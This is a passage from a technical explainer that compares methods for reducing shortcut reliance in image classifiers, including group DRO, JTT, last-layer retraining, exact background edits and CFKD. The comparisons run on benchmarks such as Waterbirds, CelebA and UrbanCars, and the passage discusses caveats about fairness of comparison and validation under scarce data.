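| Group DRO | Training and validation | 86.3% | 85.6% | 80.5% | 87.6% |
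| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 92.2% | 89.6% | 86.9% | 89.9% |
| Exact edits | None | 94.0% | 98.2% | 94.1% | Not available |

Exact edits did best wherever they were possible, and they lowered average accuracy only slightly. On Waterbirds, average accuracy was 97.9% with exact edits, 98.0% with standard training and 93.8% with last-layer retraining. On CelebA, where exact edits are not possible, group labels are the better choice.

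These comparisons favour the edits in two ways. The edits repeat the steps that created the benchmarks, with the same cut-out birds and the same types of background. Alavi also did not tune the competing methods, and JTT's 80.6% on Waterbirds is below its published 86.7%.

Networks also differ in their reliance on the background in ways that worst-group accuracy doesn't show. On Waterbirds, changing the background changed 13.1% of the standard network's predictions. The figure was 12.9% after JTT, 9.6% after group DRO, 8.4% after last-layer retraining and 1.5% after training on exact edits. Last-layer retraining removed about 70% of the errors in the worst group but only about a third of the changed predictions, which agrees with Le and colleagues' warning about the method. The 1.5% figure may slightly understate that network's reliance on the background, because it had trained on background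 swaps made with the same tool as the test.

Reweighting can also shift reliance to another shortcut. On UrbanCars, JTT reduced the background gap from 8.3 to 1.2 points but widened the second-object gap from 10.1 to 16.4. Exact edits to both the background and the second object kept each gap at about two points or less.

Group labels are of little use if a group has no training images. Each of the four cat-and-dog shortcuts contradicted the label in 5% of the 8,000 training images, independently of the others. All four would therefore be expected to contradict it in only 8,000 × 0.05⁴ = 0.05 images, so that group was probably empty. Worst-group accuracy was 34.4% with group DRO and 0.2% with JTT.

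Some methods need neither edits nor group labels. ShortcutProbe uses held-out images with ordinary class labels to find directions in a network's features that may represent shortcuts. It then refits the last layer to predict well from the full features and badly from those directions alone. In Alavi's runs, it reached 82.4% on CelebA and 88.5% on UrbanCars. But on the one-to-one version of Spawrious, the benchmark of dog breeds and locations, it scored 55.1%, the same as standard training.

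### When data are scarce

Most benchmarks have enough exceptions in their validation sets to tune a method. The *Reproducibility study* tested methods under harder conditions, with few images and a strong shortcut that was equally strong in the training and validation sets. It compared group DRO, last-layer retraining, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC with counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which adds generated counterexamples to the training set. CFKD improved generalisation most consistently. However, an independent comparison would be more convincing, because Delzer and Bender, who wrote the study, also worked on the similar counterexample method covered earlier, and Bender co-wrote the paper they credit for CFKD.

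The study also tested whether software could supply the group labels. It ran each method that needs them with the true labels and, separately, with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts a network's attribution maps into clusters so that a person can label a whole cluster at once. SpRAy had trouble with complex features and very small groups, where manual labelling is also hardest.

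Choosing settings was unreliable too, because the validation sets had so few exceptions. If the smallest group contains five images, one extra correct answer raises its accuracy by 20 points. Where exact edits are possible, they can also supply the missing exceptions. In the cat-and-dog experiment, Alavi redrew the validation images with random shortcuts, which gave last-layer retraining examples of every combination for both fitting and tuning. The edited validation images should come from different photographs than the training images, or the network may get them right from memory.
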